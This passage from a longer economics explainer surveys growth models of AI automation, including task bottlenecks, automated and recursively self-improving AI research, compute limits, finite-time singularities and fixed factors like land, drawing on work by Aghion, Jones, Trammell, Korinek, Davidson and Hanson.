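Suppose σ is below one and capital grows faster than the number of researchers. The tasks that people still do then limit research output, which approaches C·S. If σ is 0.5 and machines go from doing half of the research tasks to doing three quarters, C rises from 4 to 16 and researchers make discoveries four times as fast. But this uses up the easier ideas sooner, and growth in A gradually returns to its old rate. With φ at −2, A ends up about 59 percent higher than it would have been. A single step of automation raises growth permanently only if φ is exactly one.

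If σ is one, a single step also raises long-run growth, through the same capital multiplier as in Zeira's model. When the workforce and the number of researchers both grow at the rate n, the model gives

$$g_A = \frac{n}{1-\phi-\beta}$$

With φ at −2 and n at 1 percent, automating three quarters of the tasks instead of half raises growth only from 0.40 to 0.44 percent a year. If σ is above one, researchers are no longer essential, and capital accumulation alone can make growth explode, even without further automation. Aghion and colleagues give this as one reason to focus on values of σ below one.

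Automation can raise long-run growth even with σ below one if it continues. If machines take over a constant fraction θ of the remaining research tasks each year, C again grows at the rate g_C = θ/(1−σ) as researchers concentrate on fewer tasks. Growth then approaches

$$g_A = \frac{g_C + g_S}{1-\phi}$$

If σ is 0.5 and φ is −2, automating 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year makes g_C equal to 2 percent, which adds about 0.67 percentage points to growth. That contribution would continue even if the number of researchers stopped growing, whereas in Jones's original model growth would fade to zero.

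The table compares the two kinds of automation when the number of researchers grows by 3 percent a year, assuming that research never runs short of machines. Automation at 1 percent a year takes 69 years to cover as many tasks as the single step automates at once.

| Years after the start | Growth after a single step from 50% to 75% | Growth with 1% of remaining tasks automated each year |
|---|---|---|
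| 0 | 4.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| 25 | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| 50 | 1.2% | 1.6% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 1.7% |

The assumption about machines holds only if the capital used in research grows faster than C·S, or by more than 5 percent a year in this example. Aghion and colleagues note that it does if φ is positive, but it may not if φ is −2. In their setup, capital grows only as fast as output, which is 4.7 percent a year if the workforce also grows by 3 percent. Machines would then slowly become the scarce input, and growth would settle at 1.5 percent a year instead of 1.7.

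### How much better machines can speed up research

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, asks how much faster a lab with a fixed budget could make progress if its machines improved. Labor accounts for about two thirds of research spending in American and OECD statistics, so he usually assumes that machines account for the other third. He treats a σ of 0.5 as typical.

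A 1 percent improvement in all machines then speeds up progress by a third of a percent, and each further improvement adds less. Even infinitely productive machines would make progress only 2.25 times as fast. The machines alone would multiply research output by 1.5, and the lab could multiply it by 1.5 again by spending the third of its budget that used to go to machines on 50 percent more researchers. The limit for AI is lower, because much of the non-labor spending goes to buildings, materials and instruments that AI can't replace. If AI does only half of the machines' tasks, the limit falls to 1.44.

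The table shows the speed of progress, compared with today, when machines also take over tasks that people do now. It uses Jones's formula and assumes that machines do half of all research tasks at the start.

| Share of people's current tasks that machines take over | Machines as good as now | Machines 10 times as good | Machines infinitely good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.7 | 2.25 |
| 25% | 1.2 | 2.5 | 4 |
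| 50% | 1.4 | 4.1 | 9 |
| 90% | 2.0 | 14 | 225 |
| 100% | 2.25 | 22.5 | no limit |

Jones's threshold for transformative AI is a tenfold increase in the speed of progress. However good the machines are, reaching it requires them to take over more than half of people's current tasks. He concludes that the range of tasks machines can do matters more than exceptional performance on a few. Because φ is below one, the growth rate falls back after the initial increase, as it does after a single step of automation.

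The value of σ is again the weak point. Jones takes it mainly from his 2019 study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which found a median of about 0.5 across hundreds of scientific and technical fields. But that study measured how researchers of different ability combine in teams, and machines may not combine with researchers in the same way. He also repeats Charles Jones's point that computers have sped up calculation far more than economics research, which is good evidence that σ is below one for economics as practiced today. In pure mathematics or software design, where almost every task is cognitive, AI could take over far more of the work than in particle physics or drug development. Faster progress in a few fields would still raise overall economic growth by much less, because the products of different fields are complements too.

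### When better AI automates AI research

AI research differs from most other fields because its results can improve the machines that do the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) adapts the model of Aghion and colleagues to this case, replacing capital with computing power. It holds the number of human researchers and the amount of hardware fixed.

In the other examples, θ was a constant that the modeler chose. In Tadepalli's model, automation speeds up when AI progress does. Each 1 percent improvement in AI technology A shrinks the share of research tasks that only people can do by μ percent, and raises what a unit of computing power gets done on automated tasks by η percent. AI progress then keeps accelerating if both of these conditions hold:

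$$\frac{\lambda\,\eta}{1-\phi} > 1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\lambda\,\mu}{(1-\sigma)(1-\phi)} > 1$$

If only the condition on η holds, AI becomes extremely efficient at its own tasks, but the speed at which people do theirs limits progress. If only the condition on μ holds, AI can do more and more tasks, but the fixed stock of hardware is spread across all of them. If both hold, progress can accelerate even if AI never becomes able to do every task, because the share left to people shrinks fast enough.

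Tadepalli's baseline estimates are 1.07 for the ratio on the left and 3.45 for the ratio on the right, with σ at 0.61. When he varies the inputs over the range of published evidence, including σ from 0 to 0.83, both ratios exceed one in 49 percent of simulations. He warns against reading the 49 percent as a probability. The estimate of 1.07 is close to earlier estimates of the returns to software research, which he lists as 0.83 for computer chess, about 1.2 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. All of them are well above the one third for the whole economy, so diminishing returns are a smaller obstacle in software.

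Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reach a somewhat more skeptical conclusion with a model that doesn't divide research into tasks. They measure AI progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. By their rough calculation, a one-point rise in the index would have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive for progress to sustain its own acceleration. Since the launch of coding agents, the productivity gain per point has been around 9 percent, though it seems to be rising.

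Tadepalli counts the computing power that runs AI researchers but leaves out the computing power they need for experiments. This omission is large, since Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 10 percent of its research and development computing in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments.

### Is computing power the weak link?

Testing a new idea for training an AI model usually requires training one. If researchers' work and computing power for experiments are complements, even an unlimited number of AI researchers would eventually have to wait for results.

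Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that the prospect of an explosion depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution between research labor and hardware (σ in the rest of this section). They assume that AI can fully replace human researchers and that the amount of hardware is fixed. If σ is above one, progress explodes when φ + λ exceeds one, which they consider possible. If σ is below one, progress explodes only when φ alone exceeds one. In that case a fixed number of human researchers would already be enough for an explosion, which they find fairly implausible.

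To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If researchers become 1 percent more expensive relative to computing power, a firm that minimizes its costs uses σ percent more computing power per researcher. Wages rose a great deal relative to the price of computing, and the firms increased their computing power per researcher so much that Whitfill and Wu estimate a σ of 2.58.

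But AI models also grew during this period, so an experiment on a model close in size to the best ones needs more computing power every year. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version, in which researchers need these near-frontier experiments rather than a given amount of computing power. The cost of such an experiment rose faster than wages, and the estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

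The table shows their main estimates and several checks, with standard errors in parentheses.

| | σ between researchers and computing power | σ between researchers and near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All data | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| From 2020 on | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Different calculation of computing prices | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |

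Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar in all cases, which is too strong for the first column. The estimate there falls below one when they calculate computing prices differently, and the data from 2020 on can't rule out a value below one either.

The second column has a more basic problem because they applied OpenAI's 2024 ratio of research to training spending, one to three, to every firm and year. This in effect assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong if it did. The headcounts also include staff who do no research, and many of the wage figures come from job postings and salary websites.

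There is also some reason to doubt the first version. If computing power were all that mattered, accounting for model size should not change the estimate, but it changes it completely. Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two versions, and a year later, in a paper they wrote with Cunningham and others, they called the findings inconclusive.

### Why the bottleneck might come late

Tom Davidson had argued a few months earlier, in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), that a shortage of computing power probably wouldn't matter much at first. He was responding to researchers at Epoch AI, who had applied Oberfield and Raval's estimate of the elasticity of substitution in American factories, 0.7, to AI research. If computing power and researchers are given equal weight, that value limits software progress on the same hardware to about six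 times today's speed.

Davidson thinks σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1. The table shows how fast software would progress, compared with today, if AI multiplied the amount of research work and the hardware stayed the same.

| σ | 10 times the work | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 6 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
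| 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | none |

All the values of σ in Davidson's range give almost the same result when the work increases tenfold. He says the same of a thousandfold increase, but at that point progress is already three times as fast with a σ of 1 as with a σ of 0.83.

His main argument for a high σ is that a limit of 10 or less is implausible. After talking with people who research AI, he believes that abundant research labor could improve every part of the process, for example by designing better experiments, running them on smaller models and stopping the failures early. This is an informed judgment about the quantity in dispute, so it is weaker evidence than a measurement would be. He also argues that AI researchers would be smarter and faster as well as more numerous, while the estimates from manufacturing only reflect changes in the number of workers.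 He adds that AI researchers would think fast enough to reorganize research around scarce hardware within weeks.

Davidson's reply to the concern about near-frontier experiments is stronger. More efficient algorithms let a lab run more experiments of a given quality on the same hardware. A skeptic could argue that only experiments near the size of the best models count, and that better algorithms don't increase the number of those. But the largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI computing power, so the world can run fewer of these experiments than it could a decade ago. If they were a strict bottleneck, algorithms should have improved more slowly, and Davidson sees no sign that they did. This is strong evidence against a σ near zero. It is weaker evidence against values such as 0.5 or 0.7, because labs hired many more researchers over the same period, which could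 have made up for some of the missing experiments.

Davidson estimates a 10 to 40 percent chance that software progress alone could raise effective training compute at least 100,000-fold within a year. Effective training compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. He calls his analysis a rough research note and expects he could change his mind.

The limits in the table also depend on the equal weights, which imply that labs spend as much on computing power for research as on researchers. With σ at 0.83, the limit is about 1,000 if computing power accounts for a quarter of that spending, 32 if it accounts for half, and 4 if it accounts for three quarters. Cunningham and colleagues consider how labs divide their research budgets to be among the biggest unknowns, and ask AI companies to publish this information.

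## When full automation leads to infinite output in finite time

In the research models discussed so far, people still make the goods or do some of the research, and their limited number holds back growth. If machines can do everything, this limit disappears. More machines produce more output, which pays for still more machines and for research that improves them.

Aghion and colleagues distinguish two ways growth can then speed up. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without limit but stays finite at every date. In a Type II explosion, or finite-time singularity, output becomes infinite at a finite date. People who predict a technological "singularity" may mean either. Aghion and colleagues read the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge as predicting Type II and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who put the singularity around 2045, as predicting Type I.

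### How an equation reaches infinity

Suppose research input grows in proportion to the stock of ideas A, because better technology supplies more machines to do research. With λ at 1, the idea production function becomes

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,A^{1+\phi}$$

where c is a constant. The growth rate of A is then cA^φ, so if φ is positive, A grows faster the larger it gets. Moving every A to the left side and integrating from today's value A₀ gives

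$$\frac{A_0^{-\phi} - A^{-\phi}}{\phi} = ct \quad\Rightarrow\quad A = \left(\frac{1}{A_0^{-\phi} - \phi c t}\right)^{1/\phi}$$

The denominator falls steadily and reaches zero at the date

$$t^* = \frac{1}{\phi\, c\, A_0^{\phi}} = \frac{1}{\phi\, g_0}$$

where g₀ is today's growth rate of A. If A grows by 2 percent a year today and φ is 1, the date is 50 years away. The first doubling takes 25 years, the next takes 12.5 and the one after that 6.25, so infinitely many doublings fit into 50 years.

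With φ at 0.1, output becomes infinite in 500 years. At φ = 0, A grows at a constant rate forever, and if φ is negative, growth slows down. Any positive φ, however small, therefore leads to infinite output in finite time, but a very small one may hardly change growth over the next century.

### Machines make all the goods

When machines do every task in production, labor drops out of the production function and output is Y = AK. Economists call this the AK model. A is the output of one machine, or, if the economy made nothing but machines, the number of machines that one machine builds in a year. Capital no longer has diminishing returns, because there is no fixed number of workers to share the machines. If A grows at the rate g, output grows at

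$$g_Y = g + sA - \delta$$

If A is constant, the growth rate may be high but stays constant, whereas a rising A makes the growth rate rise too, which is a Type I explosion.

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion and colleagues, assumes that A grows at a constant rate. Philip Trammell, who evaluated the chapter for The Unjournal, points out that the explosion doesn't need this assumption. If a fixed number of people do all the research and ideas get harder to find, A grows ever more slowly, but it still grows without limit, and so does the growth rate of output.

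The table compares the two cases. The saving rate is 20 percent, depreciation is 5 percent, and A starts at 0.5 and initially grows by 2 percent a year.

| Years after machines take over production | Output growth if A keeps growing by 2% a year | Output growth with a fixed number of researchers and φ = −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7% | 7% |
| 35 | 17% | 10% |
| 70 | 37% | 13% |
| 105 | 77% | 15% |

Both columns show a Type I explosion, but someone living through the one on the right would mostly notice that growth was high.

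People might also save less once machines have made them rich. Trammell and Korinek show that if A grows at a constant rate in the standard model of saving, the saving rate can't fall fast enough to stop the acceleration unless people become ever less willing to postpone consumption as they get richer. Seth Benzell, the chapter's other reviewer, is less sure that saving will stay high. In his models, young workers save out of their wages and retired people spend what they have. Automation moves income from the young to the old, so investment can fall enough to leave later generations poorer. His result depends on who ends up owning the machines, which these equations leave out because their saving rate is constant.

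### Machines do all the research

Now suppose people make the goods without machines, so that Y = AL, while machines do all the research. With λ at 1 and constants left out, the two equations are

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = K A^{\phi}, \qquad \frac{dK}{dt} = sAL - \delta K$$

People build machines out of output, and output is proportional to A, so capital (K) roughly follows A. Replacing K with A in the first equation gives the equation from the start of this section. Output therefore becomes infinite at a finite date if φ is above zero.

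To prove this, we ignore depreciation and set sL to 1. The growth rate of A is then K/A^{1−φ} and the growth rate of K is A/K, so their product is A^φ. With φ above zero, A eventually grows faster than K. If the two grew at the same constant rate, the ratio of K to A would be constant and A's growth rate would rise with A^φ, which is a contradiction. Once A grows faster than K, the square of A's growth rate is larger than A^φ, so A's growth rate exceeds A^{φ/2}, which is enough for a singularity.

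For other values of λ, the condition is that λ/(1−φ) exceeds one. The usual estimate of this ratio for the whole economy is one third, so automating research alone would not cause an explosion. With a fixed population, growth would still fade to zero. With a growing population, long-run growth in A would rise from one third of the population growth rate to one half of it.

The ratio could be higher for machines than for people. According to a study by Ekerdt and Wu that Trammell and Korinek cite, the average researcher has become less able as more people have gone into research. Machines can avoid this effect because a lab can run many copies of its best model. Without the effect, the ratio would be about three fifths, which is still below one.

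### Machines do both

If machines make all the goods and do all the research, the equations (again without depreciation) are

$$\frac{dK}{dt} = sAK, \qquad \frac{dA}{dt} = \kappa K^{\lambda}A^{\phi}$$

To find out whether they have a solution that reaches infinity, write τ for the time remaining until that date and try powers of τ:

$$A = \frac{a}{\tau^{p}}, \qquad K = \frac{k}{\tau^{q}}$$

A then grows at the rate p/τ and K at the rate q/τ. According to the first equation, K's growth rate is sA, so q/τ has to equal sa/τ^p at every date. This is possible only if p = 1. According to the second, A's growth rate is κK^λ/A^{1−φ}, which is proportional to τ^{1−φ−λq}. This has to match 1/τ, so

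$$q = \frac{2-\phi}{\lambda}$$

If φ is −2 and λ is 1, q is 4. A then grows as 1/τ, K as 1/τ⁴, and their product, output, as 1/τ⁵. Output grows at a rate of 50 percent a year ten years before the singularity and 100 percent a year five years before it.

This works even though ideas get harder to find, because machines that build machines multiply fast enough to more than offset any fixed value of φ. At φ = −2, each time A doubles, it needs eight times as much research to keep growing at the same rate. But capital grows 16-fold in that time, so A's growth rate doubles. If φ were −10, A would need 2,048 times as much research, but capital would grow 4,096-fold, so the growth rate would again double.

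The formula gives a positive q for every φ below 2, which covers all plausible values. In his review, Trammell argues that this could have been the chapter's headline result, though the chapter implies it without quite stating it. The authors replied that they agreed with all of the reviewers' points.

Depreciation doesn't matter close to the singularity, because machines then multiply much faster than they wear out. But it can matter at the start, because if sA is below δ, machines wear out faster than people replace them, and the capital stock could dwindle before research improves the machines enough to offset this.

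### When machines do only some of the tasks

If the elasticity of substitution σ is one, an explosion doesn't require full automation. Let α be the automated share of tasks in production and b the automated share in research:

$$Y = A K^{\alpha}L^{1-\alpha}, \qquad \frac{dA}{dt} = \kappa K^{b}S^{1-b}A^{\phi}$$

L and S, the numbers of production workers and researchers, are constant. Aghion and colleagues find that output becomes infinite at a finite date if

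$$\frac{b}{(1-\alpha)(1-\phi)} > 1$$

The left side measures how much further improvement in technology an initial improvement produces after one pass through the feedback loop. Suppose machines do 75 percent of the tasks in both sectors and φ is −2. If A rises by 1 percent, the capital multiplier 1/(1−α) eventually raises capital by 4 percent. Research input then rises by 75 percent of that, or 3 percent. Because ideas get harder to find, 3 percent more research raises A by only 1 percent in the long run. Each 1 percent rise in A therefore leads to another 1 percent rise, so growth is constant. Slightly more automation makes each rise larger than the last, so growth explodes, while slightly less makes growth fade unless the population grows.

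The 75 percent threshold doesn't depend on how much of the slow progress is due to λ and how much to φ. For other values of λ, b is multiplied by λ in the condition, so only the ratio λ/(1−φ) matters. The data can identify this ratio, which is one third.

The table shows what share of production tasks machines have to exceed for an explosion, with λ at 1.

| Share of research tasks that machines do | φ = −2 | φ = −1 | φ = 0 |
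|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 92% | 88% | 75% |
| 50% | 83% | 75% | 50% |
| 75% | 75% | 63% | 25% |
| 100% | 67% | 50% | 0% |

With φ at −2, output becomes infinite in finite time only when machines do more than two thirds of production tasks, even if they do all the research. The share of production tasks that machines do, α, is also the capital share in this model. Trammell and Korinek put the capital share at 33 percent today, about half of what an explosion would require.

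This condition is correct, but its published proof was wrong. Trammell found that the last step doesn't follow, and he supplied a correct proof. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*, added a shorter proof that he got from OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2 Pro after long suspecting that a cleaner argument existed.

The shorter proof replaces K and A with k = K^{1−α} and a = A^{1−φ}, which removes the diminishing returns from each equation. Without depreciation, this leaves

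$$\frac{dk}{dt} = c_1 a^{n}, \qquad \frac{da}{dt} = c_2 k^{m}, \qquad n = \frac{1}{1-\phi}, \quad m = \frac{b}{1-\alpha}$$

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that k^{m+1} becomes proportional to a^{n+1} as both grow. Putting this into the equation for a gives

$$\frac{da}{dt} \propto a^{\,m(n+1)/(m+1)}$$

This is the equation from the start of the section, and its solution reaches infinity in finite time if the exponent is above one. The exponent is above one exactly when mn, the left side of the condition, is above one.

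### When every task is essential

These thresholds depend on σ being exactly one. If σ is below one, as most of the evidence suggests, the tasks that people still perform hold back their sector, and it matters a great deal whether those tasks are in production or in research. The table covers the case where σ is below one, people's share of tasks is fixed, and the population doesn't grow.

| Where people still do some of the tasks | Result |
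|---|---|
| Nowhere | Type II explosion for any φ |
| Only in research | Type I explosion |
| Only in production | Type II explosion if λ/(1−φ) is above one; otherwise growth fades |
| In both | No explosion; growth fades |

If people keep even 1 percent of the tasks in both sectors, neither kind of explosion happens. Growth can still be fast as automation approaches that level, because each further step raises the ceiling on output.

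*Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth*, a forum post that summarizes an economics paper, uses a modified version of Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model with a cap on the share of tasks AI can automate. The post argues that regulation, or customers who prefer a human, could keep some tasks from ever being automated.

| Highest share of tasks that AI can do | Peak growth of world output per year | Years with growth of 10% or more |
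|---|---|---|
| 100% | 85% | no end |
| 99% | 81% | 63 |
| 90% | 60% | 34 |
| 80% | 44% | 14 |
| 60% | 23% | 10 |
| 40% | 12% | 5 |
| 20% | 6% | 0 |

The exact numbers depend on Davidson's assumptions about how much computing power automation requires, so they are no better as forecasts than those assumptions. But the general pattern follows from the 90 percent cap on automation, which rules out infinite output but still allows a generation of faster growth than any large economy has ever sustained.

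### When people's share of tasks shrinks toward zero

The most delicate case lies between a fixed share for people and no share at all. An example is the steady automation in the Baumol model, where machines take over a constant fraction θ of the remaining production tasks each year. Output can't exceed A·C·L, where C is that model's multiplier on labor, so in the long run it can't grow faster than

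$$g + \frac{\theta}{1-\sigma}$$

If θ is 10 percent, σ is 0.5 and A grows by 2 percent a year, the limit on growth is 22 percent a year. An economy where machines do everything has no such limit. With A at 1 and the same saving and depreciation rates as before, it starts at 17 percent growth, passes 22 percent after about 11 years and keeps accelerating. As long as machines are the scarce input, the two economies grow at nearly the same rate, and an observer could have trouble telling them apart until growth in the first one levels off.

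The limit rises if automation speeds up. Trammell notes in his review that when research automation results from technological progress instead of following a fixed schedule, it can cause an explosion for some parameter values. Tadepalli's condition for AI research has the same form. Suppose φ is −2, σ is 0.5, and each 1 percent rise in A shrinks people's share of research tasks by 2 percent. The multiplier C then grows by 4 percent for every 1 percent rise in A. If machines are never in short supply, dA/dt is proportional to A^{−2}·A⁴, or A², and A becomes infinite at a finite date. Until that date, people still have some tasks. If each 1 percent rise in A shrank people's share by less than 1.5 percent, there would be no explosion.

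Whether growth explodes depends on how fast machines take over the last few percent of tasks. Data on the tasks firms have automated so far aren't enough to predict this speed, because the last tasks are probably harder to automate.

### Automating production versus automating research

Trammell and Korinek published their review in the *Annual Review of Economics* in 2026. In its September 2025 revision, they conclude that, under almost any standard assumptions, fully automating production would greatly raise growth and push labor's share of income toward zero. Automating research alone may or may not have a large effect.

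The difference comes from how much each result depends on disputed numbers. Sustained growth in the AK model requires only that machines produce clearly more than it costs to replace them and that people keep saving. Even if ideas ran out and A stopped rising, output would keep growing at sA − δ, at least until an input that nobody can produce, such as land, became scarce. Whether automating research leads to an explosion depends on λ and φ, and nobody knows what their values would be for machines.

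Trammell and Korinek also argue that full automation of production doesn't require a breakthrough that makes machines cheap. Suppose a robot that can do any job costs $1 million, that this price never falls, and that equipment earns a third of income in an economy without robots. As the economy grows, wages rise, while the return on ordinary equipment stays about the same. Once there is more than $500,000 of capital per worker, another robot earns more than another $1 million of equipment. From then on, firms build both, and the economy behaves like the AK model. The argument doesn't predict when this will happen, and it assumes that a robot able to do every job is possible at some price.

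The fall in labor's share is less certain than the rise in growth. If machines can build machines without labor, but producing consumer goods requires both labor and capital, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of one, consumption can grow rapidly while labor's share in that sector stays constant. Trammell and Korinek set this case aside because it holds only when σ is exactly one.

They also expect that automating research would matter more in practice than it does in isolation. It would cause at least a temporary burst of progress, because spending on computers and similar equipment is less than 2 percent of American GDP and could rise a great deal. If the burst lasted long enough, researchers could work out how to automate production, so the line between the two cases is less sharp than it is in the equations.

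### Are there enough ideas to find?

Aghion and colleagues raise several objections to their own examples. One is that the search for ideas may limit progress whether people or machines do it. They compare research to fishing and say that AI may help the fishermen but can't change what is in the pond. If the best ideas have already been found, φ is negative for machines as well.

They concede that part of the problem may come from human limits. New researchers have to learn more and more before they reach the frontier of their field, but this might not slow down an AI that can absorb far more of what is known. In a model by Agrawal, McHale and Oettl that Trammell and Korinek discuss, progress comes from combining existing ideas, and people can consider only small combinations at once. φ would be higher for research done by machines that can handle larger combinations. Neither argument shows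 that φ would rise above zero.

The objection is strong against an explosion from research alone. It is much weaker if machines also make the goods, because any constant φ then leads to a singularity. A skeptic would have to argue that φ keeps falling as technology advances, for instance because the number of useful ideas is finite. That is plausible in the very long run, and it would turn the explosion into fast but steady growth.

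A related objection is that even a superintelligence may be unable to improve some tasks much. Aghion and colleagues give the example of power plants, whose efficiency is limited by the laws of thermodynamics. Suppose machines do every task with σ at 0.5, and half of the tasks become infinitely productive while the other half never improve. All the capital then goes to the tasks that don't improve, and output per machine rises fourfold and then stops rising. With A at 1, a saving rate of 20 percent and depreciation of 5 percent, growth would rise from 15 to 75 percent a year and stay there. This rules out both types of explosion but still allows fast growth.

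### Would anyone pay for the research?

Another objection is that faster innovation could weaken the incentive to do research. Companies invest in research because a new product earns them profits until a competitor replaces it. If AI speeds up innovation, competitors replace products sooner. In the appendix to their chapter, Aghion and colleagues model innovations that take two steps, one that machines can do and one that still needs people. As machines complete their step faster, each innovation earns money for a shorter time, so companies invest less in the human step. In the extreme case, the reward falls to zero and growth tapers off.

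Trammell replies in his review that copying other people's ideas could face bottlenecks too. The model also depends on people being necessary for one of the steps and on private profit being the only reason to do research. Governments already pay for research that no company finds profitable.

Trammell (2025), in *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, examines a family of models in which incentives are central. In these models, a larger population develops more products instead of improving each one faster, so growth doesn't speed up. Inventors prefer new products because each inventor needs a monopoly to recover the cost of research.

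Trammell found that in almost all of these models, an economy could produce infinite output in an arbitrarily short time by quickly reducing its range of products and concentrating its researchers on those that remained. Any country could have tried some version of this, so either past growth was absurdly inefficient or the models are wrong. If past growth was that inefficient, automated researchers who coordinate well could speed up growth enormously, even if they were no smarter or more numerous than human ones.

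Only Alwyn Young's 1998 model avoids this implication, by assuming that adding researchers to a single product soon stops helping. Trammell finds a version of this assumption plausible, since perhaps no team, however large, could double the efficiency of an assembly line in five minutes. Technology would then have a maximum growth rate, which would rule out a Type II explosion. Full automation would still lead to the AK model with A growing at that rate, and so to a Type I explosion.

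## Land, energy and other inputs that cannot be accumulated

The explosive growth in the previous section depends on the assumption that an economy needs only machines once they can do every task. But a robot also takes up floor space, uses electricity and contains metals. If people can't produce more of one of these inputs, it may limit growth as labor once did. Economists call such an input a fixed factor, and the usual example is land.

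### Steady growth instead of acceleration

Let F be the fixed amount of land. If machines do every task, output is

$$Y = A K^{\alpha} F^{1-\alpha}$$

This is the Cobb-Douglas function with land in labor's place. The elasticity of substitution between machines and land is one, so landowners always receive a fraction 1−α of all income. If A grows at a given rate g, the usual balanced growth formula applies, because land is fixed just as the workforce was:

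$$g_Y = \frac{g}{1-\alpha}$$

Growth is therefore steady, whereas without land it would keep accelerating. Its rate depends on land's share of income. Trammell and Korinek, citing *The long-run relationship between per capita incomes and population size* (Eden and Kuruc, 2024), put the share of all natural resources below 5 percent and see no appreciable rise. This share covers only what owners earn from the resources themselves. Spending on energy is larger than the resource income included in it, because an electricity bill also covers power plants, cables and wages.

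With a land share of 5 percent, capital's share α is 0.95, because the income that used to go to workers now goes to the owners of machines. The multiplier 1/(1−α) rises from about 1.5 to 20. If A grows by 2 percent a year, output growth settles at 40 percent a year instead of 3 percent.

The economy takes a long time to get there. The table uses the assumptions of the earlier AK example, with a saving rate of 20 percent, depreciation of 5 percent and A growing by 2 percent a year. Yearly output starts at half the value of the capital stock.

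| Years after full automation | Growth without land | Land share of 5% | Land share of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7% | 7% | 6% |
| 35 | 17% | 14% | 8% |
| 70 | 37% | 22% | 9% |
| 105 | 77% | 29% | 10% |
| Long run | no limit | 40% | 10% |

For the first few decades, someone living in the economy with a 5 percent land share could easily mistake its growth for a Type I explosion.

### Hanson's model of machine intelligence

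The economist Robin Hanson worked out a similar case much earlier, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001). He models output as a Cobb-Douglas function of labor, computers and all other capital, with exponents of 0.25, 0.02 and 0.5, and counts a sufficiently intelligent machine as a worker. The exponents add up to 0.77, so doubling every input raises output by only 71 percent. Hanson chose diminishing returns so that the model would have steady growth. The equation has no term for land, but it behaves as if a fixed factor earned 23 percent of income.

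Hanson assumes that general technology improves by 1 percent a year, the population grows by 1.5 percent a year and computer prices halve every two years. While machine workers are too expensive to build, output grows by 4.3 percent a year. Once they are worth building, growth jumps to 45 percent a year, and output doubles every 18 months. The jump is sudden because machines become able to do every job at once. Hanson finds the same overall pattern in a version where computers take over jobs gradually.

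The acceleration comes almost entirely from cheaper computers. With machine workers, the long-run growth rate in Hanson's model is

$$g_Y = \frac{0.01 + 0.27\,p}{0.23}$$

where p is the rate at which computer prices fall, about 0.35 a year in his example. If prices stopped falling, growth would return to about 4.3 percent, even with machines doing nearly all the work. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, cite a halving time of roughly 2.5 years, which would give 37 percent.

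Hanson calls his estimates conservative because they assume technology improves on a fixed schedule. In a variant where technology improves with production experience, reducing people's share of income from 25 to 24.1 percent shortens the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. At 24 percent, growth accelerates without limit. So even a fixed factor with a share of 23 percent may not prevent an explosion if higher output leads to better technology.

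### When output pays for research

The same feedback occurs when people spend a constant fraction of output on research:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \kappa Y^{\lambda} A^{\phi}$$

The loop works as it did when machines did only some of the tasks, except that land rather than labor holds it back. Growth explodes if the capital multiplier times λ/(1−φ) exceeds one:

$$\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{\lambda}{1-\phi} > 1 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad 1-\alpha < \frac{\lambda}{1-\phi}$$

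The fixed factor's share therefore has to be below λ/(1−φ), which is one third for λ = 1 and φ = −2. A share of 5 percent is far below that. Erdil and Besiroglu derive the same condition and put the limit at 32 percent. Machines wouldn't have to do all the research. With a land share of 5 percent and an elasticity of one between research tasks, doing more than 15 percent of those tasks would be enough.

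Below the threshold, a fixed factor still weakens the explosion. Erdil and Besiroglu's derivation also gives a lower bound on how quickly growth speeds up. For the same λ and φ, and with f as land's share, the bound on the growth rate rises in proportion to

$$Y^{\frac{1-3f}{4-3f}}$$

| Land's share of income | Rise in the bound each time output doubles |
|---|---|
| 0% | 19% |
| 5% | 17% |
| 20% | 8% |
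| 30% | 2% |
| 33⅓% | 0% |

Some historical evidence supports the idea that growth can accelerate despite fixed land. As Trammell and Korinek point out, the same equations describe the distant past if people take the place of machines and their number grows in proportion to output. Michael Kremer used such a model in 1993 to explain why population growth sped up over a million years. However, estimates of output and population that far back are rough, and economists still disagree about how well they fit a smooth acceleration.

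### When machines are a poor substitute for land

Land's share stays at 5 percent only if the elasticity of substitution between machines and land is exactly one. If the elasticity is below one, land limits output as labor did in the Baumol model, so output can't exceed a constant times A·F however many machines there are. The table shows what happens if land's share starts at 5 percent and the economy adds machines while A stays the same.

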